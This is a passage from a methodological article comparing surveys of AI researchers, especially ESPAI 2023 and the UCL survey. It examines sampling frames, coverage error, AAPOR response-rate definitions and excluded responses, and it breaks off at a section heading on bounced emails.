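# Comparing the methodological quality of surveys of AI researchers: response rates, choice of population and excluded responses

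## The surveys compared and the stages at which people drop out

Surveys of AI researchers ask when machines might match humans at various tasks, which harms are worth worrying about and who should be held responsible for them. Journalists, policymakers and other researchers quote the results as the opinion of the field. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), for instance, compares AI models' estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment with those that 1,321 AI researchers gave in 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. These figures describe AI researchers in general only if the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

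Two teams disagree in print about who has handled that problem better. One is AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The other is a group at University College London (UCL) around Cian O’Donovan, which fielded its own survey in summer 2024 and first reported it in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In October 2025 Grace defended the methods of ESPAI 2023 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and used the UCL survey as a foil. It was 53% larger than ESPAI 2023, she granted, but its methodology "appeared worse in most relevant ways":

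- Its response rate was 4%, against 15% for ESPAI 2023.
- The UCL team did not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who do not.
- The team had chosen the survey population itself, and not transparently.
- It had apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys.

In March 2026 the UCL team criticised ESPAI 2023 on different grounds. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that the survey "was framed in ways that undermine the value of its findings". They object that AI Impacts treated researchers as having privileged access to the future and asked them for probabilities, including that of human extinction. In their view, such questions reveal little about how uncertain or divided researchers are, and leave no room for researchers with other kinds of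 concerns. The paper does not answer Grace's charges one by one. A footnote calls the FAQ "an interesting response" (the reference list dates it to 2024, but the AI Impacts blog dates it to 31 October 2025). However, the paper's methods section gives counts that can be used to check several of the charges, and it reports a response rate of 7.6%.

Grace mostly objects to how the UCL team obtained its sample, while the UCL team mostly objects to the questions AI Impacts asked. Both could be right, since the quality of a survey's sample doesn't determine the quality of its questions.

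Each team has a reason to want the other's result taken less seriously. Grace is defending the finding that the median AI researcher puts at least a 5% chance on human extinction or something similarly bad. O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, and they present this as "a corrective" to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on catastrophe and still worry more about disinformation.

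### Who surveyed whom

The dispute concerns two of a longer series of surveys, and the organisers of the others wanted to know different things. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wanted to find out how expert opinion was distributed on when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and how dangerous it would be. ESPAI continues this kind of forecasting survey. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in ESPAI 2023 are identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the results can be compared over time. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents for each round.

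Other teams asked about attitudes. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers about governance, such as whom they trust and whether safety deserves a higher priority. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers and the public whether AI systems could come to have experiences. O'Donovan and colleagues discuss three more surveys: one by Bao and colleagues that groups AI scientists by how they perceive risks and benefits, one by the Pew Research Center that compares experts with the public, and one of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The UCL survey also belongs in this group. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, sees its answers as valuable for what they show about researchers' current perceptions of risk,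 not for their predictive power.

| Survey, by who ran it | Year fielded | Researchers or experts who answered | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | Forecasts of human-level AI and its risks |
| AI Impacts, ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | 352 | Forecasts of AI progress and its consequences |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 | Views on ethics and governance |
| AI Impacts, ESPAI 2022 | 2022 | 738 | Rerun of ESPAI 2016 |
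| AI Impacts, ESPAI 2023 | 2023 | 2,778 | Rerun with a wider pool of invited authors |
| AI Impacts, ESPAI 2024 | 2024 | 1,580 | Rerun |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, UCL survey | 2024 | 4,260 | Values, worries and views on the public's role |
| Bao and colleagues | published 2025 | 2,352 | Perceived risks and benefits, compared with the public |
| Pew Research Center | published 2025 | 1,013 | Attitudes of experts and the public |
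| AAAI panel | published 2025 | 475 | The field's view of its own direction |
| Dreksler and colleagues | published 2025 | 582 | Beliefs about subjective experience in AI |

### From the population to the analysed responses

The respondent counts in the table include only the people who remain after losses at several stages. Researchers start with a target population, the people whose opinions the survey claims to describe, and need a list of people to invite, called the sampling frame. Their invitations reach some of the people on the list, some of those start the questionnaire, and some of those finish it. The researchers then analyse some or all of the responses they receive.

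For the UCL survey, O’Donovan and colleagues give most of the counts. Their list held 165,226 authors, they invited 99,516, and 7,595 started. Of these 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The share of the list that survives to the end is the product of the shares that survive each step:

$$\frac{99{,}516}{165{,}226}\times\frac{7{,}595}{99{,}516}\times\frac{5{,}318}{7{,}595}\times\frac{4{,}260}{5{,}318}\approx 0.60\times 0.076\times 0.70\times 0.80\approx 0.026$$

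The published results therefore rest on about 2.6% of the list. This percentage alone doesn't show whether the results are biased, because losing people biases a result only when they would have answered differently from those who stay. The first factor only reduced the survey's precision somewhat, because the team picked its 99,516 invitees at random and left out the other 40%. The second factor could have biased the results, because the invited researchers decided for themselves whether to take part.

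The earliest loss isn't included in the product, because nobody keeps a register of AI researchers and so nobody knows what fraction of them a given list contains. AI Impacts built its 2023 list from people who had published at six venues, and the UCL team built its own from papers on the preprint server arXiv. An engineer who trains models at a company and never publishes is on neither list, while a social scientist who studies AI may well be on the UCL list. Survey methodologists call the resulting error coverage error, and inviting more people from the same list doesn't reduce it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made an objection of this type in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, where she pointed to specialist conferences on AI ethics as the top venues for that subject. ESPAI 2023's six venues include none of these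 conferences.

Next, some people drop out because the invitation never reaches them. AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people in 2023, which was everyone on its list whose contact details it could find. Some authors have no findable address, others have changed jobs since the paper that lists their old one, and some invitations go to spam. If people who move from universities to companies think differently about AI, outdated addresses could bias a result slightly. It is hard to know how much, since the sender can't tell whether an unanswered email went to spam or was read and ignored.

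Far more people drop out when deciding whether to begin than at any other stage. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 entered any answer, and 7.6% of those the UCL team invited started its questionnaire. The rest did not take part at all, which is called unit non-response. Mitchell, who was one of them, told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails in which strangers ask her to do more work, and she guessed that the people who do reply are more junior or keener to be heard. Grace concedes that researchers in the AI safety community are probably more likely than others to take part, and that a few people decline because they disapprove of such surveys, but argues that both groups are small. In contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the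 field's potential. Observers disagree even about the direction of the bias, which is a good reason to measure it.

The two surveys differ greatly in how many people started but did not finish. About 95% of the people who answered anything in ESPAI 2023 reached its last page of questions, while 70% of those who started the UCL survey completed it. Part of the gap may come from what counts as starting. Grace reports that around 15% of the people who look at ESPAI's questions leave without answering any, and AI Impacts excludes them when calculating the 95%. If the UCL team's 7,595 includes people who opened the questionnaire and closed it without answering, ESPAI would not have counted some of the UCL survey's drop-outs. AI Impacts also paid its respondents and the UCL team did not, which could easily affect who finishes.

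Grace works through the worst case for ESPAI 2023, in which the 5% who dropped out were exactly the 5% least concerned about extinction. Including them would move the true median to roughly the 47th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, where the answer is still a 5% chance of extinction. With a 30% loss, the same assumption would move the median to about the 29th percentile (0.20 divided by 0.70), where the answer to a question on which people disagree could be quite different. Drop-outs are unlikely to be sorted this neatly, but the calculation shows that losses at this stage could distort the results of ESPAI 2023 very little and those of the UCL survey a good deal more.

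In the last stage, the researchers themselves remove responses. The UCL team kept only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked "yes" on the consent form. Its final dataset has 1,058 fewer responses than its count of completed surveys, which is the one-fifth reduction that Grace complained about. Removing responses can improve a dataset if they came from people clicking at random, but it can make the dataset worse if the people removed had something in common.

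Some people whose responses were analysed skipped individual questions, which is called item non-response. Of the 4,260 people in the UCL dataset, 3,718 answered the question about their greatest worry, so the 3% figure for existential risk comes from about 87% of them. In ESPAI 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the extinction question. This is why only 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered the version that *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* uses as its benchmark; it doesn't mean that half of them refused. On average, 96% of those who saw a standard question answered it, though this excludes free-text questions, which people skip more readily. Random assignment distorts the results no more than the random draw did in the UCL survey.

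### Why a larger sample does not repair a skewed one

Grace believes that ESPAI 2023, with 2,778 respondents, was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation called its survey of 4,260 the largest to date. AI Impacts also describes ESPAI 2024 as the largest "conducted at the time", but this cannot be right, because it had 1,580 respondents, fewer than the 2,778 that the same web page gives for 2023.

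A large sample reduces random sampling error. If 4,260 randomly chosen people split evenly on a question, the 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points either way. With 475 people, as in the AAAI survey, it is about 4.5 points. These margins apply only if chance alone decided who answered.

Suppose it did not. Imagine 100,000 invited researchers, exactly half of whom are worried about some risk, and let the worried ones reply at a rate of 10% and the others at 5%. The organisers receive 5,000 worried answers and 2,500 unworried ones, and report that 67% of AI researchers are worried, with a margin of error of about one point. If they invite twice as many people they will again find 67%, only with a smaller margin. In general, the expected squared error of an estimated share is

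$$B^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

where $B$ is the bias, $p$ is the share that the procedure finds on average and $n$ is the number of respondents. Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. In the example it already makes up only about a thousandth of the total, so the organisers would be spending their money on the wrong term. A random sample of 475 in which everybody replied would get much closer to the truth.

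A survey of an audience at Harvard University suggests how much the choice of respondents can affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on the subject gave an average probability of 50.5% to extinction or severe disempowerment before the event began. The researchers who answered the original question in ESPAI 2023 averaged 16.2%. The choice of respondents does not explain the whole gap, because the organisers also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of letting people give any number, and asked more than two years later. But the audience had selected itself by interest in the topic, and surveying a thousand more attendees of the same kind would probably not have brought the average down to 16%.

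A sample that is representative overall can still misrepresent a minority within it. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) cites British health surveys, all described as nationally representative, that put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% in one and 6% in another, although they showed no such discrepancy for the European majority. The same could happen with AI researchers. Women make up 18% of the UCL survey's respondents, and O’Donovan and colleagues report that 8% of them, against 4% of men, worry most about bias in AI systems. That comparison depends on whether the several hundred women who replied are typical of women in the field, which the headline total of 4,260 respondents doesn't show.

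## Who counts as an AI researcher

No register of AI researchers exists, so each survey team has to choose its own target population and then find a sampling frame that comes close to it. Coverage error arises when the frame misses members of that population or includes people outside it.

Its size depends on how many people are missing and how differently they think. Let $m$ be the share of the target population that is missing from the list, and let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the shares of listed and missing people who hold some view. Even if everyone on the list answered, the survey would be wrong by

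$$p_{\text{in}}-\big[(1-m)\,p_{\text{in}}+m\,p_{\text{out}}\big]=m\,(p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}})$$

Suppose a fifth of AI researchers are missing from a survey's list, and 60% of them hold a view that only 40% of the listed people hold. The survey will report 40% when the true figure is 44%. This error is the missing share (20%) multiplied by the difference in views (20 percentage points), so it is small if few researchers are missing or their views are similar to those of the people listed. People on the list who aren't AI researchers distort the result in the same way, in proportion to their share of the list.

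How many people a survey leaves out depends on which population its organisers claim to describe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports ESPAI 2023, refers only to authors in its title, and its list of people who published at six particular venues in 2022 is close to complete. But it also concludes that most AI researchers saw a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe, and many AI researchers published at none of those venues that year.

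The UCL team's list contains some people who arguably don't belong. O'Donovan and colleagues say they want to hear from the scientists "working directly on developing and seeking to understand" AI, but their list also includes social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it as a tool. Karanam, writing for a general audience, describes the respondents simply as computer science researchers. About 5% of respondents said their job involved AI only slightly or not at all. If their answers differed from everyone else's by 20 percentage points, they would shift the overall result by one point.

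Whether sociologists of AI belong in the sample depends on the survey's purpose. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives direct knowledge of technical progress as the main strength of expert surveys, and on that view there is little reason to include them. The UCL team wanted to understand how researchers think about their responsibilities, a question that sociologists of AI could reasonably answer too.

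### Lists, random draws and hand-picked groups

Once a team has its list, it can invite everyone on it, which makes the survey a census of the list. A census has no sampling error, so any errors come from the list itself or from people who don't answer. The team can instead draw names at random, so that everyone on the list has a known chance of an invitation. The margin of error then indicates how far the people drawn are likely to differ from the whole list, but it doesn't account for people who were never on the list.

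Other teams do not select respondents at random. In a purposive sample, the organisers choose people or groups who suit the survey's purpose, and in a convenience sample they take whoever is easy to reach. The chance that a given researcher would be selected is unknown in both cases, so an ordinary margin of error has no clear meaning.

Real surveys mix these methods. Müller and Bostrom, for example, hand-picked four groups and tried to reach everyone in each: participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants at two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The choice of groups affected the results, since people from the philosophy and general-intelligence conferences expected very bad outcomes more often than those in the two technical groups. The pooled average therefore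 depends on how many people were in each group.

### The venue lists behind ESPAI

AI Impacts initially surveyed researchers from two conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that it listed everyone who had published in 2021 at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The team split the list at random with another team that was planning its own survey, then wrote to the roughly 4,271 people in its half whose addresses it could find. The survey therefore went to a random sample of these researchers, although the organisers divided the list to share the names, not to save effort. Zhang and colleagues had used the same two conferences in 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports forecasts from 296 researchers.

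In 2023 AI Impacts expanded its list from two venues to six by adding the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR). It also stopped sharing the names. Grace and colleagues collected approximately 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found addresses for 20,066 of them (92%), though some addresses no longer worked. They wrote to all of them, so ESPAI 2023 was an attempted census. AI Impacts says that respondents to ESPAI 2024 had published at "top AI venues". Grace treats the 2023 expansion as one of the biggest changes in the series, so the 2024 list presumably came from the same six venues.

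Tripling the number of venues could have changed the results by itself, so Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had not. The two groups' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) differed by about a quarter of a year. The gap was also well under a year for nearly all the specific tasks and occupations. It was about six years for the full automation of labour, but respondents put that event 93 years away. The new venues evidently hadn't brought in people with very different expectations, and 529 of the participants had published at both an old and a new venue. The comparison suggests that swapping one machine learning venue for another makes little difference, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI Impacts added a different type of venue.

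The population also changes even when the list of venues stays the same. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the number of papers at five of the six venues, all except JMLR, rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. Most people who publish at these conferences now can't have been publishing there in 2016, when AI Impacts ran its first survey. If the median forecast changes between rounds, some researchers may have changed their minds, or newcomers may hold different views. In 2022, AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or the one by Zhang and colleagues, so that it could compare the same people's answers over time.

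The list covers only a single year of publications. A researcher who publishes at one of the six venues every other year therefore has about an even chance of being on the list for any given round, while one who publishes there every year is always on it. This favours prolific authors, and authors from large groups where everyone's name goes on several papers.

### The UCL survey's arXiv list

The UCL team (O'Donovan and colleagues) took its names from arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers without peer review. The team collected 43,325 articles dated from 1 January 2020 to 23 February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence (cs.AI), machine learning (cs.LG), computer vision (cs.CV) and computation and language (cs.CL). These articles yielded 165,226 names, from which the team drew its invitees at random.

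The resulting list is more than seven times as long as the one for ESPAI 2023. Even if the UCL list includes everyone on AI Impacts' list, it has at least 143,000 other authors. The two surveys mostly cover different people, which matters when someone uses one to refute the other.

The UCL list includes more people who publish occasionally, because its window is four years long. It also covers computer vision and language processing properly, whereas AI Impacts misses researchers who publish only at those fields' own large conferences, none of which is among its six venues. But the UCL list must also contain more people who wrote one paper as students in 2020 and have since left for other work, and it contains people whose papers no reviewer has ever accepted. Including this last group is a flaw if the survey is meant to cover leading researchers, which requires a filter for quality, but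 not if it is meant to cover everyone who does AI research.

### Was the UCL population opaque?

Grace's complaint had two parts, that the UCL team had selected the survey population itself and that the selection was not transparent.

The first part applies to every survey discussed here. AI Impacts chose its six venues itself, and Grace and colleagues call them "top-tier" without explaining why the main vision and language conferences don't qualify. Grace seems to have had in mind a team that judges people's expertise one at a time or lets a link spread by word of mouth, since AI Impacts contrasts its venue list in its FAQ with "less transparent judgments of expertise or organic spread". The UCL team instead applied a rule about categories and dates, which is as mechanical as a rule about venues and years.

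The second part is weaker now than it may have been when Grace wrote in October 2025. In March 2025, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation published the first version of its report with a summary that gives the number of researchers who answered but not the source of their names. The paper that followed a year later names the repository, the categories and the dates, and gives the number of articles, authors and invitations, so another team could try to rebuild the list.

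A complete list of articles in the four arXiv categories would probably be much longer than 43,325. That total comes to about 40 articles per working day over the period, and arXiv's daily listing for machine learning alone was regularly longer than that. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* counts 56,800 papers at its five conferences between 2014 and 2024. If their number grew at a steady rate, roughly 28,000 of them appeared between 2020 and 2023. The four categories hold most of these papers, as well as papers from the vision and language conferences, journal articles, rejected papers and papers that were never submitted anywhere, which is too many for a total of 43,325.

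So some step must have reduced the number of articles before O'Donovan and colleagues counted the authors, but they don't describe it. It may well have been harmless. If they downloaded a random subset, or if their software stopped at a maximum number of articles per month, the authors they found should be much like those they missed. But if they kept only papers that had a legible email address or matched certain keywords, the list could over-represent some kinds of researcher. The later random draw would not have corrected this, because it was made from the names already on that list.

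The UCL team also doesn't explain how it obtained email addresses. AI Impacts explains that it looked for them in the papers themselves, in other AI publications and elsewhere, and reports how many it found. arXiv's catalogue doesn't include authors' email addresses, so the UCL team must have obtained them in some other way, and it is unlikely to have found one for all 165,226 people. Perhaps it drew its sample only from people whose addresses it had. In that case the random sample represents reachable authors. This is also true of ESPAI 2023, but AI Impacts reports that 8% were unreachable.

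The charge of opacity was too strong given what is now public, but it is partly justified. The UCL team would resolve most of it with one paragraph explaining how it selected 43,325 articles from arXiv and how it got addresses from a list of 165,226 names.

### Why call a random draw a convenience sample?

O’Donovan and colleagues describe their method as a "purposive, convenience sampling approach", but a few lines later they write that the invited authors were "randomly selected". These descriptions conflict, because purposive and convenience samples are not random. A reader who knows the terms will assume from the first description that the team wrote to people it knew or could easily find.

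The label most likely describes how the team chose its list, not how it drew names from it. arXiv is a convenient source, and the team chose it because it is popular with researchers in companies and the public sector. The team also compares its approach with that of Bao and colleagues, who built a list from Web of Science, a commercial index of scholarly publications, and wrote only to the corresponding authors (usually one per paper, who handles enquiries about it).

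On this reading, the words "purposive" and "convenience" accurately describe the choice of venues but undersell the sampling that followed. Every author on the list had the same chance of being drawn, which is as good a random sample as any in this literature. Subject to who answered, the sample supports conclusions about the people on the list, but not about other AI researchers, and the label is a fair warning of that limit. The same warning would fit ESPAI, because AI Impacts also chose its venues on purpose, though it doesn't use the term.

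### Objections to venue lists

Margaret Mitchell, writing in Scientific American, criticised ESPAI for leaving out the two main AI ethics conferences, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). People who publish there study the harms that AI systems already cause. ESPAI's questions cover harms as well as technical milestones, including how worrying it is that AI might worsen injustice. It is odd to put that question to thousands of machine learning specialists but invite specialists in the subject only if they also publish at the venues the survey samples.

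By headcount, though, the omission can't have changed the results much. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. If the two conferences had added 1,000 people to AI Impacts' 21,800, with the same response rate as the others, and all who responded had given less than 5%, the figure would have fallen to 55.3%. Mitchell's objection is stronger if it is about whose judgement deserves weight. A survey that counts every author equally gives a small group of specialists little influence on the overall result, even if it invites them. Reporting their answers separately would address this.

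The UCL list only partly meets her objection. Researchers often post work on the ethics and governance of AI in arXiv's computers and society category (cs.CY), which the UCL team did not use. Such a paper would put its authors on the list only if they had also filed it under one of the four chosen categories.

The missing language and vision conferences are a bigger gap than the missing ethics conferences, although critics mention them less. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of people who published at computational linguistics conferences, whose organisers put their target population at 6,323. In the extreme case where none of these people were on AI Impacts' list and all would have answered less than 5%, the share answering 5% or more would fall from 57.8% to about 45%, no longer a majority. This is very unlikely, because some of them were surely on the list, and 36% of those who answered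 the 2022 survey agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Counting that agreement as an answer of 5% or more, which is crude, gives a combined figure of about 53%.

A different complaint is that venue lists include too many people. A master's student who ran some experiments for one NeurIPS paper counts as much as a professor who has published there for 20 years. AI Impacts' breakdown by seniority suggests that including junior researchers affects the results a little. Citations make almost no difference, as 59.0% of respondents with over 1,000 citations gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56.3% of those with over 10,000. Time in the field matters more, and the figure falls to 48.0% among people who had spent at least 20 years in their current area. A survey restricted to these veterans would have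 found somewhat less worry. The UCL team's longer window should include more students who contributed to only one paper, but 71% of its respondents hold a doctorate and another 22% some other graduate degree.

Language and region can also skew a survey's sample. O'Donovan and colleagues offered their questionnaire only in English and point out that everyone they invited had published in English. The English form therefore probably deterred few people on the list, but the list left out researchers who publish only in Chinese or Japanese. Of the respondents who named a country, 8% worked in China and 11% in the UK. The UK probably doesn't have more AI researchers than China, but the UCL team hasn't published the countries of the people it invited, so readers can't tell how much of the imbalance comes from the list and how much from who chose to reply to a British university.

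The imbalance could affect the results. Among ESPAI 2023 respondents who forecast high-level machine intelligence and stated where they had studied, about 39% had taken their first degree in Asia. This group expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. A list with too few such people will make the field seem to expect it later than it does.

### An engineer with no papers

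Suppose that the unpublished engineer mentioned earlier has spent five years training large models at a leading AI company. Most people would consider her an AI researcher, or close enough to one that her opinion would be useful in a survey about the pace of AI. The table shows whether she would qualify for each survey.

| Survey | Where the names came from | Whom the organisers invited | Would the engineer be invited? |
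|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | A random half, where they had addresses | No |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | Everyone with a findable address | No |
| UCL survey | Authors in four arXiv categories, 2020–24 | A random 60% | No |
| Bao and colleagues | Articles in Web of Science | Corresponding authors | No |
| Pew Research Center | AI conferences | Authors and presenters living in the US | Only if she had given a talk |
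| AAAI panel | The association's own community | Members of that community | Only if she had joined |
| Müller and Bostrom | Four chosen groups | Everyone they could reach in each group | Only if she belonged to one |

A researcher at an AI company who has never submitted anything to a conference could still be on the UCL survey's list if she contributed to a technical report on arXiv. AI companies sometimes post long reports there that list everyone who worked on a model. Google's report on its Gemini models, posted in December 2023, names hundreds of people. Her email address might be hard to find, however, because a report with hundreds of names rarely prints an email for each.

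The UCL team hoped that recruiting through arXiv would reach researchers outside universities, and 23% of its respondents work in industry, government or elsewhere in the public sector. However, the survey included only people who had authored at least one paper. O'Donovan and colleagues expect surveys of this kind to miss more researchers in future, since companies now dominate AI research and have reasons to keep it secret.

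How much it matters that a survey misses researchers in industry depends on the question. Grace and colleagues found that respondents in industry and academia gave the same median chance, 5%, of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In the UCL survey, 7% of researchers in industry worried most about hype, against 4% of those in universities. Even if industry researchers had made up half the sample, the overall figure would have risen by only about one percentage point. These comparisons are encouraging, but they cover only industry researchers who publish, and they don't separate the few frontier companies from the many others.

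For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. If engineers at these companies who don't publish share their colleagues' view, surveys that sample only published authors understate how seriously the field as a whole takes that possibility.

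The formula at the start of this section gives a rough idea of how far the headline results could move. For the UCL survey, suppose that people like the engineer make up a fifth of all AI researchers and that 15% of them worry most about existential risk, five times the reported share. The true figure would be a little over 5% instead of 3%, which is still a small minority. ESPAI 2023 found that a majority gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That finding would no longer hold if the missing people made up more than about 13.5% of the field and all of them gave a lower chance. If half of them gave at least 5%, the finding would hold however many were missing.

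Interviewers such as Field and colleagues can reach an engineer at an AI company by asking a contact there for an introduction. But they can't estimate how many people agree with her, because they chose whom to interview. A survey team would need staff lists from the companies to do both, and none of the surveys in the table had them.

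## How response rates are calculated and compared

Grace gives the UCL survey's response rate as 4%, and the team that ran the survey gives 7.6%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the two sides counted different people as having responded. A third figure, 5.3%, is easier to defend than either.

Most survey researchers calculate response rates using the rules of their professional body, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). According to AAPOR's *Response Rates Calculator*, before those rules appeared in the late 1990s, researchers calculated response rates in almost any way they liked and often confused them with completion rates. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the rules. AI Impacts doesn't, but it publishes enough counts for a reader to apply them.

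### A code for every name on the list

In AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023), every person in the sample gets one final code, and the codes fall into four groups: people who answered, eligible people who didn't, people who may or may not be eligible, and people who turn out not to be. For an email survey of named authors, the main codes work like this:

| What happened | Code | Place in the formulas |
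|---|---|---|
| The author finished the questionnaire | 1.1, complete | $I$ |
| The author answered a good part of it and stopped | 1.2, partial | $P$ |
| The author answered a little and stopped | 2.12, break-off | $R$ |
| The author opened it and answered nothing | 2.1121, refusal | $R$ |
| The author finished it after the survey had closed | 2.27, non-contact | $NC$ |
| The email bounced | 3.219, unknown eligibility | $U$ |
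| The author never replied | 3.22, unknown eligibility | $U$ |
| The author died before the survey began | 4.11, not eligible | Left out |

There is also a small group of eligible people who couldn't take part for reasons such as illness or language, $O$. AAPOR splits $U$ into three counts, which make no difference here. Four of its six response rates are then

$$\mathrm{RR1}=\frac{I}{I+P+R+NC+O+U}\qquad\mathrm{RR2}=\frac{I+P}{I+P+R+NC+O+U}$$

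$$\mathrm{RR5}=\frac{I}{I+P+R+NC+O}\qquad\mathrm{RR6}=\frac{I+P}{I+P+R+NC+O}$$

RR1 is the lowest of the six rates and RR6 is the highest. RR2 and RR6 count partial responses as answers. RR5 and RR6 leave everyone of unknown eligibility out of the denominator. RR3 and RR4 are RR1 and RR2 with $U$ multiplied by $e$, the estimated share of people of unknown eligibility who are eligible.

The Pew Research Center's expert survey shows why $e$ matters. Pew wanted experts who live in the United States, so a person who never replied may not have been eligible. Suppose that in a hypothetical survey of this kind, 1,000 people complete it, 14,000 never reply, and 40% of the nonrespondents live in the US. RR1 is 1,000 out of 15,000, or 6.7%. RR3 is 1,000 out of 6,600, or 15.2%. RR5 is 100%, because the 1,000 who answered are the only people known to be eligible. To prevent results like this, AAPOR allows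 RR5 and RR6 only if there are no cases of unknown eligibility, or if it is valid to assume that all such cases are ineligible.

ESPAI and the UCL survey don't have Pew's problem of unknown eligibility. Someone who published at NeurIPS in 2022 belongs to the population of ESPAI 2023 whether or not they read the invitation, and the UCL team likewise treated everyone on its list as eligible. When a whole list is eligible, AAPOR tells researchers to recode the unknown cases as eligible people who didn't respond. $U$ is then zero, so RR1 equals RR5 and RR2 equals RR6. The UCL team's choice of RR6 is therefore legitimate as far as the denominator goes, and the team did divide by all 99,516 invitations, but the numerator is still in dispute.

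### When an unfinished questionnaire counts

AAPOR lets each team decide how much of a questionnaire must be answered for a response to count as partial, provided the team can justify its threshold and sets it before collecting data. In one of AAPOR's examples, a response is complete if the person answered more than 80% of the questions, partial if they answered 50% to 80%, and a break-off if they answered less. A team can also name its crucial questions, and require answers to all of them for a complete response and at least half for a partial one.

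A break-off is a type of refusal, so it counts in the denominator of the response rate but not in the numerator, just as an explicit refusal does.

A completion rate is the share of people who finished a survey among those who started it, so it ignores everyone who was invited but never started. In the UCL survey, 7.6% of those invited started and 70% of those finished, so 5.3% of those invited completed it. A survey that only enthusiasts open could have a completion rate near 100% and a response rate near zero. ESPAI 2023's 95% is a completion rate, so it is no evidence about the roughly 85% of people who never answered any questions.

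### Three rates for the UCL survey

The UCL team sent 99,516 invitations. Depending on whom one counts, the rate is

- 7.6%, if everyone who started counts (7,595 people);
- 5.3%, if only those who finished count (5,318);
- 4.3%, if only the responses that the team analysed count (4,260).

O'Donovan and colleagues report their 7.6% response rate as RR6. That is correct only if all 2,277 people who started the survey but didn't finish it answered enough questions to count as partial respondents, which under AAPOR's example threshold means at least half.

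That is hard to believe. AI Impacts reports that around 15% of the people who started ESPAI left without answering anything. If the same share of the UCL survey's starters did so, about 1,140 of the 2,277 gave no answers at all, and AAPOR codes them as refusals. RR6 could then be at most 6.5%, and lower still if some of the others gave up after a few questions. The 7,595 may also include people who read the consent form and declined.

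The UCL team's paper doesn't state a threshold for partial responses. AAPOR leaves that choice to researchers, but counting everyone who started the survey as a partial response would eliminate the category of break-off. The team also analysed only completed surveys, so people who stopped halfway raise the response rate to 7.6% without contributing to the findings. Excluding them gives a rate of 5.3% (RR5, and also RR1) for the responses the paper analysed.

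Grace doesn't show how she calculated the 4%, but it matches the number of analysed responses divided by the number of invitations. She evidently knew that more people had completed the survey, since she complains in the same sentence that the UCL team excluded 20% of them. Dividing the number of completed surveys by the number of invitations would have given 5%.

Her lower figure could still be correct. AAPOR counts a questionnaire that researchers later find to be fake as a non-interview, which removes it from the numerator. If the 1,058 missing responses were invalid in that sense, the response rate is 4.3%. If they were genuine answers that the team excluded for some other reason, they still count as responses, and the rate is 5.3%.

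### ESPAI 2023 and its bounced emails

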